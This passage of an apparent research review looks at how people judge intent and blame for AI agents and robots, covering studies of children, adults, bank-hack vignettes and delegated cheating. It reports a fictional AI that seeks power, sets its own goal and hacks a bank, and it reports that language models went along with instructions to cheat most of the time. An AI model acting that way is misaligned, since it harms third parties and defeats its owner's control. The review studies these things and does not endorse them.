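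Alicke also thought that people's feelings distort these assessments. When people dislike someone or are upset by the harm, they tend to exaggerate how much control the person had, which justifies the blame they already want to assign. On this view, perceived intent can result from blame as well as cause it.

### Awareness, intentionality and free will

Alicke's account and that of Malle and colleagues were both developed for humans, whose ability to form intentions is usually taken for granted. With a machine, people must first decide whether it can intend anything. In *Holding Robots Responsible*, Bigman, Waytz and colleagues propose that people will hold robots more responsible the more they attribute certain mental abilities to them. The article is theoretical and reports no new experiments.

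One ability is awareness of the situation. A young child who fires a gun without understanding the danger gets little blame, and people would similarly excuse an agent that could not tell customer records from junk. Another is intentionality. Bigman and colleagues doubt people will see desires in robots, but argue that people do see robots as able to believe an action will have a certain outcome. The last is free will, the ability to do otherwise. Predictable behaviour makes a robot seem less free, so Bigman and colleagues expect people to attribute more free will to machines as their workings become harder to understand.

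They use "intentionality" in two senses, though. They define it as a belief about what an action will lead to, but they also write of robots understanding and selecting their own goals. An agent could know that a cancellation would delete the records while pursuing a goal its owner had set. It could also set its own goal, like the AI that chose to hack bank accounts in one of Carro and Lagnado's stories, without foreseeing the consequences. More autonomy gives an agent more freedom to choose its goals but doesn't necessarily improve its foresight.

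The claim about free will also implies that people may blame an agent partly because they don't understand it. An owner who can't work out why an agent cancelled a service may see a free choice, even though the agent followed its developer's training as closely as a more predictable system would have.

Bigman and colleagues add that people will attribute more responsibility to robots that look human, and to robots that can do more damage.

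### From autonomy to perceived intent

*Children's Psychological and Moral Attributions to a Humanoid Robot* (Lopez-Mobilia, 2015) reports the most direct test of the link from autonomy to intent. In the study, 67 children, aged five and seven, met "Robbie", a robot about two feet tall. For some children, an adult appeared to operate Robbie through a cable and announced each action, for example "I'm making Robbie stand up". For the others, there was no cable and the adult only commented, "Robbie's standing up". The children then heard that another child had built a block tower and was saving it to show friends. Robbie walked over and knocked it down with a punch.

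Children answered questions on a scale from 0 ("no, not at all") to 3 ("yes, a lot"). When asked whether Robbie had knocked the tower down on purpose, children who had seen the self-moving robot averaged 1.63, while those who had seen the controlled robot averaged 0.84. This is a medium effect (0.60), but the comparison included only 49 children.

Blame did not follow the same pattern. Lopez-Mobilia combined three questions: whether it was Robbie's fault, whether Robbie was bad and whether Robbie should get in trouble. The average was 1.75 for the self-moving robot and 1.60 for the controlled one, a difference that could easily be chance. The children held the adult far more accountable in the version with the cable, which shows they understood who was in control, but they held Robbie accountable in both versions.

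Lopez-Mobilia nevertheless found an indirect effect through perceived intentions. Children who saw the self-moving robot rated it 0.62 points higher on whether it could do things on purpose, and each extra point on that question went with 0.21 more points of accountability:

0.62 × 0.21 ≈ 0.13

The estimated effect is therefore about an eighth of a point on a scale from 0 to 3, and its 95% confidence interval (0.003 to 0.381) only just excludes zero. Lopez-Mobilia concludes that autonomy affected accountability only through perceived intentions. A more cautious conclusion is that autonomy made the robot seem more capable of acting on purpose, and that any resulting change in blame was too small for the experiment to detect as an overall difference.

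The link between perceived intent and accountability was also inconsistent. Among children who saw the controlled robot, those who thought it could act on purpose held it more accountable. The study found no reliable link among children who saw the robot move by itself, the group that matters most for judging autonomous agents. A follow-up with 44 children and a self-moving robot did find the link.

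Some of the children's explanations were more subtle than their ratings. One seven-year-old said that a computer controlled Robbie and a person controlled the computer, "but if he ever has free time it's controlled by him."

*Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness* (Gary, 2014) used a similar contrast with adults, but for credit instead of blame. In one of its four studies, 80 Americans watched the same four-minute video of the robot Robovie helping a man named Matt design a Zen rock garden. Beforehand, half read that Robovie spoke, moved and made eye contact on its own while an experimenter in a hidden room monitored the recording. The others read that the hidden experimenter was controlling Robovie.

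| Rating of Robovie (0 to 6) | Acting on its own | Remotely controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological agency | 2.95 | 1.38 |
| Credit for specific ideas | 3.05 | 1.33 |
| Credit for overall contribution | 3.53 | 1.83 |

Everyone saw identical behaviour, so the description must have caused the differences in perceived agency and credit. Both effects were large, at just over 1. When Gary adjusted for perceived agency, the gap in credit for the overall contribution shrank from 1.70 points to 0.57 and was no longer statistically significant.

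This result is much stronger than Lopez-Mobilia's, but it is less informative about intent. Gary's agency scale covered remembering, thinking, planning, conveying and understanding feelings, self-restraint and telling right from wrong, but not whether Robovie had meant to do anything. Credit also differs from blame. If a hidden person supplied the ideas, that person deserves the credit for them, whatever kind of mind Robovie has. In a later study, Gary separately varied who controlled the robot's speech, movement and gaze, and found that perceived agency depended on who controlled its speech. AI agents act largely through language, so people may be especially likely to see a mind behind what they do.

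### From perceived intent to blame

The evidence for the other link is stronger, because researchers can vary what an agent knows or intends by changing the story. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". Jarvis knew about the pollution in some versions but not in others. Depending on the weather, either a dry season left the water badly polluted and many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody suffered.

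Participants blamed Jarvis much more when Jarvis knew about the pollution. Knowledge explained about 22% of the variation in blame (again measured by partial eta squared), while the type of agent explained about 4%. Participants attributed similar levels of knowledge to the human, the company and the robot. Average agreement that Jarvis "wanted" to pollute the water was below the midpoint of the scale in every version, including those where Jarvis knew.

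People can blame an AI substantially for knowingly taking a risk, even if they don't think it wanted to do harm. Stuart and Kneer did not vary desire, and every robot in their stories made its own decisions, so their experiment is evidence about how knowledge affects blame, but not about the effects of desire or autonomy.

Stuart and Kneer also asked whether people mean it literally when they agree that a robot "knew" something. Participants rated four wordings: Jarvis knew, Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), Jarvis had information, and Jarvis was aware. Participants did not favour the more cautious wordings for the robot, and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people do mean it literally. But participants could agree with all four statements, so they did not have to choose between literal and figurative knowledge. Whether an AI can really know or intend anything is a separate philosophical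 question.

A series of three experiments about George, a factory robot, varied intent more directly. American participants read that George worked alongside Lucy, who maintained the machines. In the intentional versions, George had learned that it could work faster without her interference. In the accidental versions, it had a technical malfunction. The harm differed between experiments:

| Experiment | Participants | What George did |
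|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | Crushed Lucy's head, killing her |
| 2 | 186 | Cut Lucy's finger or fingers |
| 3 | 151 | Changed the work protocols, which cost the company orders and about 20% of a quarter's profit |

Participants blamed George more in the intentional version than in the accidental one every time. When Lucy died, the effect size was 0.65. The first experiment also included a neutral story, which did not say whether George killed Lucy intentionally or accidentally. Participants blamed George more in the intentional story than in the neutral one, but the difference was smaller (0.35). The malfunction in the accidental story is itself an excuse, so comparing that story with the intentional one probably overstates how much intent matters.

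The researchers expected intent to raise blame by making George seem to have more of a mind. In the first two experiments, participants attributed more capacity for feeling to the intentional George, and this statistically mediated part of intent's effect on blame, though perceived agency did not. However, participants gave George low ratings for feeling in every version, between 1.8 and 2.9 on a seven-point scale. The intentional story about Lucy's death also included a statement that it was unclear whether George felt remorse, which might have made people think about feelings.

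In the third experiment, participants saw no more of a mind in George when it intentionally disrupted production than when it malfunctioned, but they still blamed it more for the intentional disruption. An AI's apparent intentions can therefore affect how much people blame it even if they don't think it has a richer mental life.

Intent may also help explain why people often blame AIs less than humans. *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* compared nearly identical wrongs by humans and AIs. In its first study, participants judged the humans more blameworthy and their acts more intentional. *Perceptions of violations by artificial and human actors* (2022) also reports less blame for artificial agents. Blame for them depended more on ability and intention than blame for humans did, except when the violation was a harm. This exception covers most of the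 cases that worry people about AI agents.

### Blame without intent

According to the path model, people can blame an AI for harm it didn't intend if they think it should have prevented the harm and could have. An agent that chooses its own steps seems to have had the chance to choose different ones, so greater autonomy might increase blame without affecting perceived intent.

van der Woerdt and Haselager, in *When robots appear to have a mind*, tested a related idea, that people distinguish between failing for lack of ability and failing for lack of effort. A student who studied hard and failed an exam gets sympathy, while one who went to parties instead gets blame. In the experiment, 63 people watched seven videos of a small robot failing at tasks. In one, the robot was supposed to put a toy giraffe in a box. Participants in the lack-of-ability group saw the giraffe slip from its hands,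 and those in the lack-of-effort group saw the robot grip it properly and then throw it away.

On a five-point scale, participants gave the robot that seemed not to try an average of 2.80 for agency, meaning control over the situation and the ability to make its own decisions. The robot that seemed unable averaged 2.12. Blame was also higher for the robot that seemed not to try, at 2.04 compared with 1.55, although both averages were low. Participants were no angrier with this robot, which threw the toy away, and no keener to get rid of it.

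This is consistent with the idea that people blame a robot more when it could have done better. But a robot that throws a giraffe across the room also appears to do it on purpose, so the videos changed how intentional the act seemed as well as how capable the robot seemed of doing better. A better test would compare two accidents, one caused by a robot that could see the box and one by a robot that couldn't.

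The same distinction suggests another explanation for Dawtry and Callan's study of ABTAC, the military robot whose gunfire may have killed a girl. Participants blamed the robot more when it had better sensors. They may have thought the sensors made it more likely to notice her, without believing that it meant to hit her.

In the software-bill story, then, what the agent can see may matter as much as how freely it acts. Suppose two agents both cancel services overnight without approval, but one can see only the billing page while the other can open each account and see what it contains. They are equally autonomous in choosing what to cancel, but the second had a much better chance of discovering the customer records. People who follow the path model should blame the second agent more, provided they think checking was part of its job.

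### Does blame come first?

The studies so far treat perceived intent as something people judge before they assign blame. But anger at a harm could also lead them to see intent in it.

There is good evidence that when people judge other humans, a person's motive affects how much they see that person as the cause of harm. In a 1992 experiment, Alicke asked participants about a driver who had an accident while speeding home. They were more likely to name the driver as the main cause if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, even though his motive had no bearing on the physical cause of the crash.

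The philosopher Joshua Knobe found a similar effect on judgments of intent. In his 2003 experiment, a company chairman approves a project to make money, knowing but not caring that it will also harm the environment or, in another version, help it. Of the people who read the harmful version, 82% said that he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the beneficial version said that he had helped it intentionally. If people judge AI agents in this way, they may call the loss of the customer records intentional because it was bad, at least if the agent knew about the deletion rule.

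Bigman and colleagues expect something similar with robots. They argue that suffering makes people look for an intentional agent, so robots will seem more capable of intention as they do more damage. Lopez-Mobilia's first study fits this prediction. Children who had seen Robbie move by itself rated its ability to do things on purpose at 1.18 on average before it destroyed the tower, and 1.85 afterwards. Ratings did not change reliably among children who saw the controlled robot.

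However, the children had just watched Robbie walk up to a tower and punch it, which was fairly good evidence that it could act on purpose. Watching it carefully add a block might have had the same effect. The rise also affects the estimate of mediation, because Lopez-Mobilia averaged the ratings from before and after the destruction. The mediator was therefore partly based on ratings from children who already knew what Robbie had done.

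Other results count against a simple blame-first account. Before the tower fell in Lopez-Mobilia's follow-up, children rated how able Robbie was to act on purpose. Those who gave higher ratings were more likely to say afterwards that it was Robbie's fault. Their blame can't have caused the earlier ratings, but children who tend to treat robots as people might both rate Robbie higher and blame it more.

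Stuart and Kneer's results are even harder to explain by anger at the outcome. Participants blamed Jarvis, the robot, less when people fell ill than when rain prevented the harm. If harm led people to blame the robot and then to see a guilty mind in it, they should have judged it more harshly when people fell ill. When the agent knowingly caused illness, participants also attributed less knowledge to the robot than to the human. Stuart and Kneer suggest that real harm makes people look for a human who can answer for it. They had not predicted this pattern, and the separate comparisons behind it are statistically weak, so it needs replication.

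Intent and blame may influence each other. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman's reply to the path model, argues that people may go back and forth between judging the agent, working out the causes and imagining what could have happened differently. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, which defends the path model, points to a limit on this, which is that communities expect people to justify their blame with evidence. Someone who accuses an agent of acting on purpose may therefore have to explain how they know. That expectation could make people more careful, but it could also lead an angry person to look for evidence after they have made up their mind.

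Gary measured agency and credit at the same time, and warns that the Robovie results therefore show a strong association between them but not that one causes the other. The figures that van der Woerdt and Haselager published make the problem concrete, because they allow the calculation to be done in both directions. In standardised units, the type of video had an effect of about 0.43 on perceived agency and 0.29 on blame. The indirect effects are:

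Video → agency → blame: 0.43 × 0.85 ≈ 0.36

Video → blame → agency: 0.29 × 0.76 ≈ 0.22

With agency as the mediator, the indirect effect is large enough to account for the whole effect on blame. With blame as the mediator, it accounts for about half of the effect on agency. This difference doesn't establish that agency comes first, because the researchers measured agency with five questions and blame with one, and a variable measured less precisely usually looks like a weaker mediator even if it comes first.

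Participants also found the robot less predictable when it threw things away. Adjusting for predictability removed the effect on blame, just as adjusting for agency did. People may therefore have blamed the robot because it seemed in control or because it surprised them, and the statistics can't show which explanation is right.

Mediation analysis can still test whether a proposed explanation fits the data. If autonomy had raised blame for Robbie without changing perceived intentions, perceived intent could not have been the reason. To go further, researchers would have to vary both the owner's approval and whether the agent had found the customer records, and tell some participants nothing about what the agent had found. If the lack of approval increased blame only among those participants, they would probably be making assumptions about the agent's intent or knowledge. If it increased blame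 just as much among participants who knew that the agent had not found the records, autonomy would have to be affecting blame in some other way, such as by making the agent seem responsible for checking.

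## What changes when the user gives only the goal and the agent chooses the means?

An owner who tells an agent to cut the software bill chooses the goal but leaves the means to the agent, while one who tells it to cancel a particular service chooses both. Carro and Lagnado tested whether this difference affects blame. In their stories, a widely used AI hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

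### Three versions of a bank hack

In Study 1, the user, Henry Brown, asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI picks the method. Participants saw the AI as the main cause and blamed it more than Brown, giving it an average of 78 out of 100 and him 45. They also explained their ratings in their own words. About 26% of the explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned that somebody had broken a rule.

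Study 2 varied how much the user and the AI each decided. In the low-autonomy version, Brown is a "malicious user" who tells the AI to get money by infiltrating accounts at Zonda National Bank. The medium version repeats the story from Study 1. In the high-autonomy version, Brown gives no instruction. He mentions that he has political ideas and wants to fund a campaign, which triggers power-seeking behaviour in the AI. It infers that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank to get it. Each participant read one version and rated both Brown and the AI.

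| Average rating (0 to 100) | Low: user sets goal and means | Medium: user sets goal, AI chooses means | High: AI sets goal and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for the AI | 47 | 74 | 73 |
| Blame for the user | 87 | 50 | 49 |
| Causal contribution of the AI | 62 | 80 | 78 |
| Causal contribution of the user | 82 | 51 | 48 |
| Foreseeability for the AI | 52 | 69 | 69 |
| Foreseeability for the user | 81 | 42 | 41 |

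When the AI chose the means, participants blamed it about 26 points more and blamed Brown 37 points less. When the AI also set the goal, the average blame for each changed by less than a point. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could have blamed the AI more without blaming Brown any less.

The medium version corresponds to the software-bill story with one instruction, and the high version to the one where the agent sets its own goal. These results suggest that people would blame the agent about equally in both. But hacking a bank is far outside what Brown asked for, whereas cancelling subscriptions is an obvious way to cut a software bill, so the shift in blame might be much smaller when the agent picks a method its user could have expected.

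Carro and Lagnado recruited 159 people for Study 2, but the three groups they report (54, 56 and 52) add up to 162. Some averages also differ slightly between tables, and the statistics for Studies 3 and 5 imply more participants than they recruited. These discrepancies are too small to cast doubt on differences of 26 or 37 points.

The finding of no difference between the medium and high versions is less certain. Based on the spread of the ratings, the margin of error is about ±11 points for the AI's blame and ±13 for Brown's, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the AI setting its own goal.

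### Why the AI's own goal made so little difference

Carro and Lagnado suggest that people look for whoever intended the action, meaning whoever acted knowingly, purposefully and without outside constraint. That was Brown in the low version and the AI in the medium and high versions. In both of those, the AI chose to hack the bank and this choice did the damage, so it may not matter much who first wanted the money. This is an interpretation, because Carro and Lagnado did not ask participants to rate the AI's intent, its autonomy or anyone's control over it.

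Participants in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* read about a human and an AI making a legal decision, with low, moderate or high involvement by the AI. In contrast to the bank story, the responsibility they assigned changed at each step. On a seven-point scale, the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76, and the human's fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87. The paper notes that the scenarios also described how much authority the human had and how far they could intervene, so each step probably took some control away from the human. In the bank story, Brown has no say over the hack in either the medium or the high version. He has already lost the control that matters most for the harm by the medium version, which may be why blame levels off.

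The wording might also have contributed. In the medium story, the AI "figured out on its own" what to do, "took the initiative" and "ultimately decided, autonomously". The high story has less of this language stressing independence, even though its AI is meant to be more autonomous, so readers may have seen the two AIs as about equally independent.

Wording alone probably can't explain the larger jump between the low and medium versions, though. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose dangerous home cure put several people in hospital. One group read that Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, and the other read that the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. On average, the two groups assigned the AI almost the same responsibility,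 49.9 and 49.1 out of 100. A more detailed analysis found that the first wording increased the responsibility assigned to the AI by students with little experience of AI. However, Carro and Lagnado's phrases are stronger than a change of grammar because they specify who made the decision.

Oddly, Brown still got 49 points of blame in the high version, where he asked for nothing. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people may assume humans keep ultimate control over even very capable AI. Participants also disagreed a lot, with a standard deviation of 35 in their ratings. And in the story, Brown's remarks trigger the AI's behaviour. Participants rated the likelihood of the hack without him at only 48 out of 100 on average, so many must have thought his remarks made a difference, though he had no obvious way of knowing that they would.

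The foreseeability ratings are also hard to justify from the facts of the story. The AI breaks into the same bank in the low and medium versions, so it should be equally able to foresee that people will lose money. But participants rated the outcome as 17 points more foreseeable to the AI that had chosen the hack on its own. They may have assumed that an AI that weighs its options also considers the consequences, or they may have blamed it first and then credited it with more foresight.

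### When a human follows the AI's instructions

In Study 3, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. An AI tells Brown either to make money by infiltrating the bank's accounts or just to make money, and Brown carries out the hack without help. The table combines blame from this study and from the low and medium versions of Study 2.

| Blame (0 to 100) | Instruction to hack the bank | Instruction only to make money |
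|---|---|---|
| AI that carries out the hack | 47 | 74 |
| Human who carries out the hack | 87 | 94 |
| Human who instructs the AI | 87 | 50 |
| AI that instructs the human | 57 | 26 |

A human who hacked the bank got more blame than an AI that did the same. The gap was about 20 points when they had chosen the means themselves and 40 points when they were following an explicit instruction. The instruction reduced blame for the AI a fair amount but hardly reduced it for the human.

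Research on crimes with two human participants supports this. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, told 90 people in the UK about Adam, who gives Ben detailed instructions for attacking a woman. Ben attacks her and she dies. Participants blamed Ben slightly more than Adam (91 compared with 83 out of 100), although Ben said he would not have done it without Adam's instructions. In the bank story, by contrast, participants blamed the AI that carried out an explicit instruction 40 points less than the man who gave it.

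Carro and Lagnado's explanation is that a human can refuse. If Brown follows a criminal instruction, people infer that he was willing to commit the crime, but an AI that complies may seem to be doing only what its user made it do.

Studies 2 and 3 had different participants, so the comparison between human and AI hackers is not randomised, and those in Study 3 were about seven years older on average. The swapped stories are also rather strange. The AI wants the money to launch "its own political campaign", and the version with the explicit instruction calls it a "rogue AI system", which might have increased blame for it. But these details are unlikely to explain a 40-point gap between the two hackers.

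### The part that plans and the part that acts

Study 5 described the AI as two separate parts. A language model turned Brown's request into a series of steps and directed an "agentic tool", which retrieved login details and made the transfers.

When Brown had asked for the hack, participants blamed him (93) much more than the language model (48) or the tool (50). When he had asked only for money, they blamed him (28) much less than the language model (70) or the tool (79).

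In the last of these stories, the tool got about nine points more blame than the language model, even though the language model made the plan. The difference is only just statistically significant, but it suggests that people consider closeness to the harm as well as who chose the means, as they seem to have done with Ben. Another possible reason is that the story describes the tool as acting "autonomously" and attributes the decision to hack the bank to "the AI" as a whole, so participants may not have known which part made the choice.

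Blame for Brown was also much lower when the AI was divided, at 28 compared with 50 in the medium version of Study 2, even though he gave the same instruction. Carro and Lagnado think people spread responsibility more widely when a story has more contributors. Blame for Brown also fell when Study 4 added a careless developer. Both comparisons are again between studies with different participants.

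Carro and Lagnado also report that dividing the AI into two parts reduced its causal rating from 79.5 to 68.7. They say the second figure is the average for the two parts, but it is the rating for the language model alone. The average is 73.5, so the drop is about half as large as reported. The average blame for the two parts, about 75, is almost the same as for the undivided AI.

### Separating the user's intent from the AI's autonomy

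The biggest problem with the main result is that two things changed at once between the low and medium versions. The AI gained the freedom to choose the means, and Brown stopped asking for a crime. In the low version he orders a bank robbery, and the text calls him malicious. That difference alone is enough to explain why people blamed him less in the medium version.

The rise in blame for the AI is better evidence that autonomy matters, since the AI hacks the bank either way. But each participant rated both parties, and the AI may look less bad beside a user who asked for the hack than beside one who only wanted money. Asking some participants to rate only the AI would help rule this out.

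A better experiment would vary the user's intent and the agent's freedom separately. With the software-bill story, it would need four versions:

| | Owner names the service to cancel | Agent chooses what to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Owner only wants to save money | Owner names the service, believing that nobody needs it | Owner says "cut the software bill" |
| Owner secretly wants the customer records destroyed | Owner names the service, knowing that the records will go | Owner says "cut the software bill", hoping that the agent will pick that service |

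In all four versions, the records disappear and the agent knows the same facts about the service. Participants would learn the owner's real wishes from something the agent never sees, such as a message to a friend. If the agent's freedom affects blame, people should blame the agent more when it chooses the service, whatever the owner wanted. If people respond only to the owner's intent, it should make no difference who chose the service.

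Carro and Lagnado's low version resembles the story in which the owner names the service in order to destroy the records, and their medium version resembles the one in which an innocent owner says "cut the software bill". They have no equivalent of the other two stories, but they mention that one could be written by making the user's request part of a red-teaming exercise, an authorised attempt to find a system's weaknesses. Brown could then ask for the hack explicitly without meaning anyone harm.

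Cheung and colleagues ran an experiment of roughly this kind with two humans. Adam tells Ben to either kill or only "rough up" Veronica, and Ben kills her either intentionally or by accident. The researchers tested all four combinations on 136 people. When Adam wanted her dead, participants blamed him as much as Ben (about 92 each). When he did not, they blamed him less than Ben (85 compared with 94). Ben's intent made no reliable difference to how they judged the two men. But almost everyone in these stories got a very high blame rating, because Adam ordered a violent attack in every version and Veronica always died. A less serious harm, such as the lost records, would leave more room for differences to appear.

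The AI never asks for permission in Carro and Lagnado's stories. Brown either orders the hack beforehand or has no say in it. The low version therefore doesn't show how people would judge an agent that proposes a plan and waits for approval, because a user who approves a plan may not have thought of it and may not understand it.

### When people want cheating but don't ask for it

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people cheat much more when they can give a machine a goal without spelling out what it should do. This makes it more plausible that an owner would say "cut the software bill" while hoping that the records will vanish.

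The main task was a simple game. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen, and each result had to be reported. A reported 1 paid one cent, a 2 paid two cents and so on, so participants earned the most if every roll was reported as a 6. In Study 1, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 5". Some trained the machine by picking one of three sets of example reports, one honest, one partly dishonest and one all sixes. Others set a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" and left the machine to choose which rolls to change.

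| Who reported the rolls, and how | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Participant reported them | 95% |
| Machine, following explicit rules | about 75% |
| Machine, trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| Machine, given a goal on the dial | about 15% |

Study 2 produced similar results with people who had chosen to delegate. About half of the participants did so, whichever method was on offer.

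For the last figure in the table, Köbis and colleagues counted people who used the dial as honest only if they chose full accuracy, one of seven positions. Someone who set the dial at random would count as honest about 14% of the time, which is very close to the result. Köbis and colleagues also compared the numbers that ended up in the reports and reached the same conclusions. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues later used the same kind of dial in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* and published the full spread of choices. With the original labels, 31% of participants chose maximum profit and only 11% chose full accuracy, so they were not choosing at random.

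Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. Participants who cheat with explicit rules have to write down the lie, but with the dial they can ask for profit without saying how the machine should get it. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, compares this to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

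Engelmann and colleagues tested whether people cheated because they didn't know exactly what the machine would do. Half of the 788 participants could preview the reports that each position on the dial would produce. They tried about 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 for the other group, and predicted their profits more accurately, but they asked for just as much cheating. Changing the labels to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" lowered the average setting from 4.8 to 3.6, so the word "cheating" apparently deterred participants more than knowing what the machine would do.

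Engelmann and colleagues also point out that the original methods of delegation differ in too many ways to tell what caused the large drop in honesty. Writing six rules is a different task from setting a dial, and only the dial came with the word "profit". The drop is real, but we can't attribute all of it to leaving the means to the machine.

Köbis and colleagues then let people give instructions in ordinary language, as they would to an AI agent today. By the participants' own account, about 25% of these instructions asked for some cheating. This was similar to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. Participants asked humans and machines to cheat about equally often. Some instructions only hinted at cheating. Scientific American quotes one participant who told the agent to do the right thing but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

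When told to cheat as much as possible, humans complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models, which newer ones have since replaced, complied about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in a similar game about taxes. These results fit the assumption that Carro and Lagnado think leads people to judge human hackers more harshly, which is that humans often refuse dishonest instructions, so going along with them reveals something about the person.

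A user can also let the agent choose the means but rule some out. The most effective safeguard Köbis and colleagues tested was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that forbade the model to misreport the rolls under any circumstances. A general reminder about honesty and fairness did much less to stop the newer models from cheating. But a user who hopes the model will cheat has no reason to add the prohibition.

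In these experiments, Köbis and colleagues measured what people do when they delegate, but didn't ask anyone how much blame the participants or the machines deserved. The results still matter for blame because real observers usually have no narrator to tell them what the user wanted. In Carro and Lagnado's story, the user asked only for money, and the narrator made clear that he hadn't asked for a crime. As Rahwan notes, an observer who sees in a log that somebody told an AI to "maximize my profit" can't tell whether the request was innocent or a veiled instruction to cheat. An observer who assumes it was innocent may be too lenient with the user, and one who assumes the worst may blame someone like Brown for a crime he never wanted.

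## What changes when the agent must ask permission at each step?

An owner who tells an agent to "cut the software bill" and goes home can later say they didn't know what it did. That is harder to claim if the agent asked before each cancellation and the owner approved the one that destroyed the customer records. Most people would probably expect the owner to get more blame, and the agent less, when the agent asks first.

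No published experiment appears to have tested how people judge an agent that must ask permission at each step. The closest evidence comes from stories about machines that a human operates, supervises or monitors, and from studies of people who give the approval themselves. Any conclusion about blame when agents ask permission is therefore an inference from similar cases.

### Operated, supervised and autonomous machines

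Furlough, Stokes and Gillan had 164 people read about workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. In some stories the human operated the robot, and in others the human only monitored an autonomous robot. Participants then divided the blame among the human, the robot and environmental factors. According to NC State's press release, *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, people usually blamed the human who operated a robot, but usually blamed the robot when it was autonomous. The paper's abstract describes a smaller shift. Robots without autonomy got almost as little blame as the environment, and autonomous robots got almost as much as the human, but humans still got the most blame overall.

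An ask-first agent falls somewhere between these two robots, because it decides what to propose but cannot act until the owner agrees. If people assign blame according to control, the agent's share should also fall between those of the two robots.

The effect of supervision was much smaller when researchers described it in only a few words. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) had 3,315 Americans each read about an AI program, a robot or a human that caused harm in medicine or war. The agent was described as either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". Participants held the autonomous agents more responsible and wanted to punish them more, but the label explained only about 1% of the variation in either rating (a small effect size of about 0.23). Whether the agent was a human or a machine mattered far more, explaining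 35% of the variation in responsibility ratings.

Supervision made about as much difference for humans as for machines, so people may slightly excuse anyone who works under supervision. People also held the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. The ask-first version of the software-bill story might produce a larger effect, because "supervised by a human" doesn't specify whether the supervisor knew about the decision or could have stopped it, whereas an owner who approved the cancellation clearly knew about it and could have refused.

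Asking permission probably won't remove all blame from the agent. When Lima and colleagues asked participants how much to punish AIs and robots, on a scale from 0 to 3, the average answer was 1.42. Yet participants tended to disagree that punishing a machine would deter it or achieve retribution, and they opposed letting machines own the assets they would need to pay compensation. People who want to punish a machine despite seeing little point in it may be partly reacting to the harm, regardless of who was in control.

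### When one driver fails to correct the other

Cars driven jointly by a human and a machine are a closer parallel to approving an agent's steps, because one driver can correct the other's mistake. When the main driver heads for a pedestrian and the standby driver fails to step in, both have made a mistake, but people who read such stories rate the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale that combines blame and causal responsibility. A machine that drives alone and kills a pedestrian scores about 76. For the same driving, it scores about 60 when a human on standby also fails to react.

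By contrast, when the main driver is on a safe course and the standby driver swerves into the pedestrian, people mostly blame the standby driver, whether human or machine.

An owner who approves a bad cancellation is like a standby driver who fails to step in, because the agent proposes something harmful and the owner doesn't catch it. By analogy, the agent should get less blame than it would for acting alone, and the owner should get more than the agent. If anything, the owner has less excuse than the driver, because the owner can take hours to decide and the records are safe until they approve, while the driver has only seconds to prevent a crash that will happen if they do nothing.

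A machine can also shift blame towards its user by asking for attention. Kettle, McCarty and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Monitoring Requests on Publics' Assignment of Blame and Praise*, studied self-driving cars that may need the human to take over. Participants read about collisions and near-misses and watched matching videos, some of which included a virtual assistant that asked the driver to monitor the road. Participants blamed the driver more when the assistant was present, and praised the car more when it alerted the driver.

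In the path model, the request probably gives the driver a more obvious obligation to prevent the crash, but it may do little to increase their ability to prevent it. TU Delft's *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants mainly blamed the drivers of partly automated cars, even though they recognised that these drivers were less able to avoid the crash. An owner who approves a long list of cancellations could likewise have a clear duty to check it but little real ability to do so.

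Kettle and colleagues also found that participants saw the car as more human-like when it had the assistant. An agent that asks before it acts has less autonomy than one that doesn't, but asking might make it seem more like someone with a mind. These two changes could have opposite effects on how much people blame the agent.

### Assistants that only advise

An agent that must ask permission at each step could be seen as an adviser, since the owner makes every final decision. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) suggests that people would still hold such an agent partly responsible. The study asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI system that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, but never controlled the car. The system was active in some versions and switched off in others. Participants rated how far they agreed that the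 driver and the system were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100.

When the car crashed, participants rated the system 47 points higher and the driver 28 points lower if the system was active than if it was inactive. Whether the system spoke or vibrated made no difference, and participants consistently described it as a tool.

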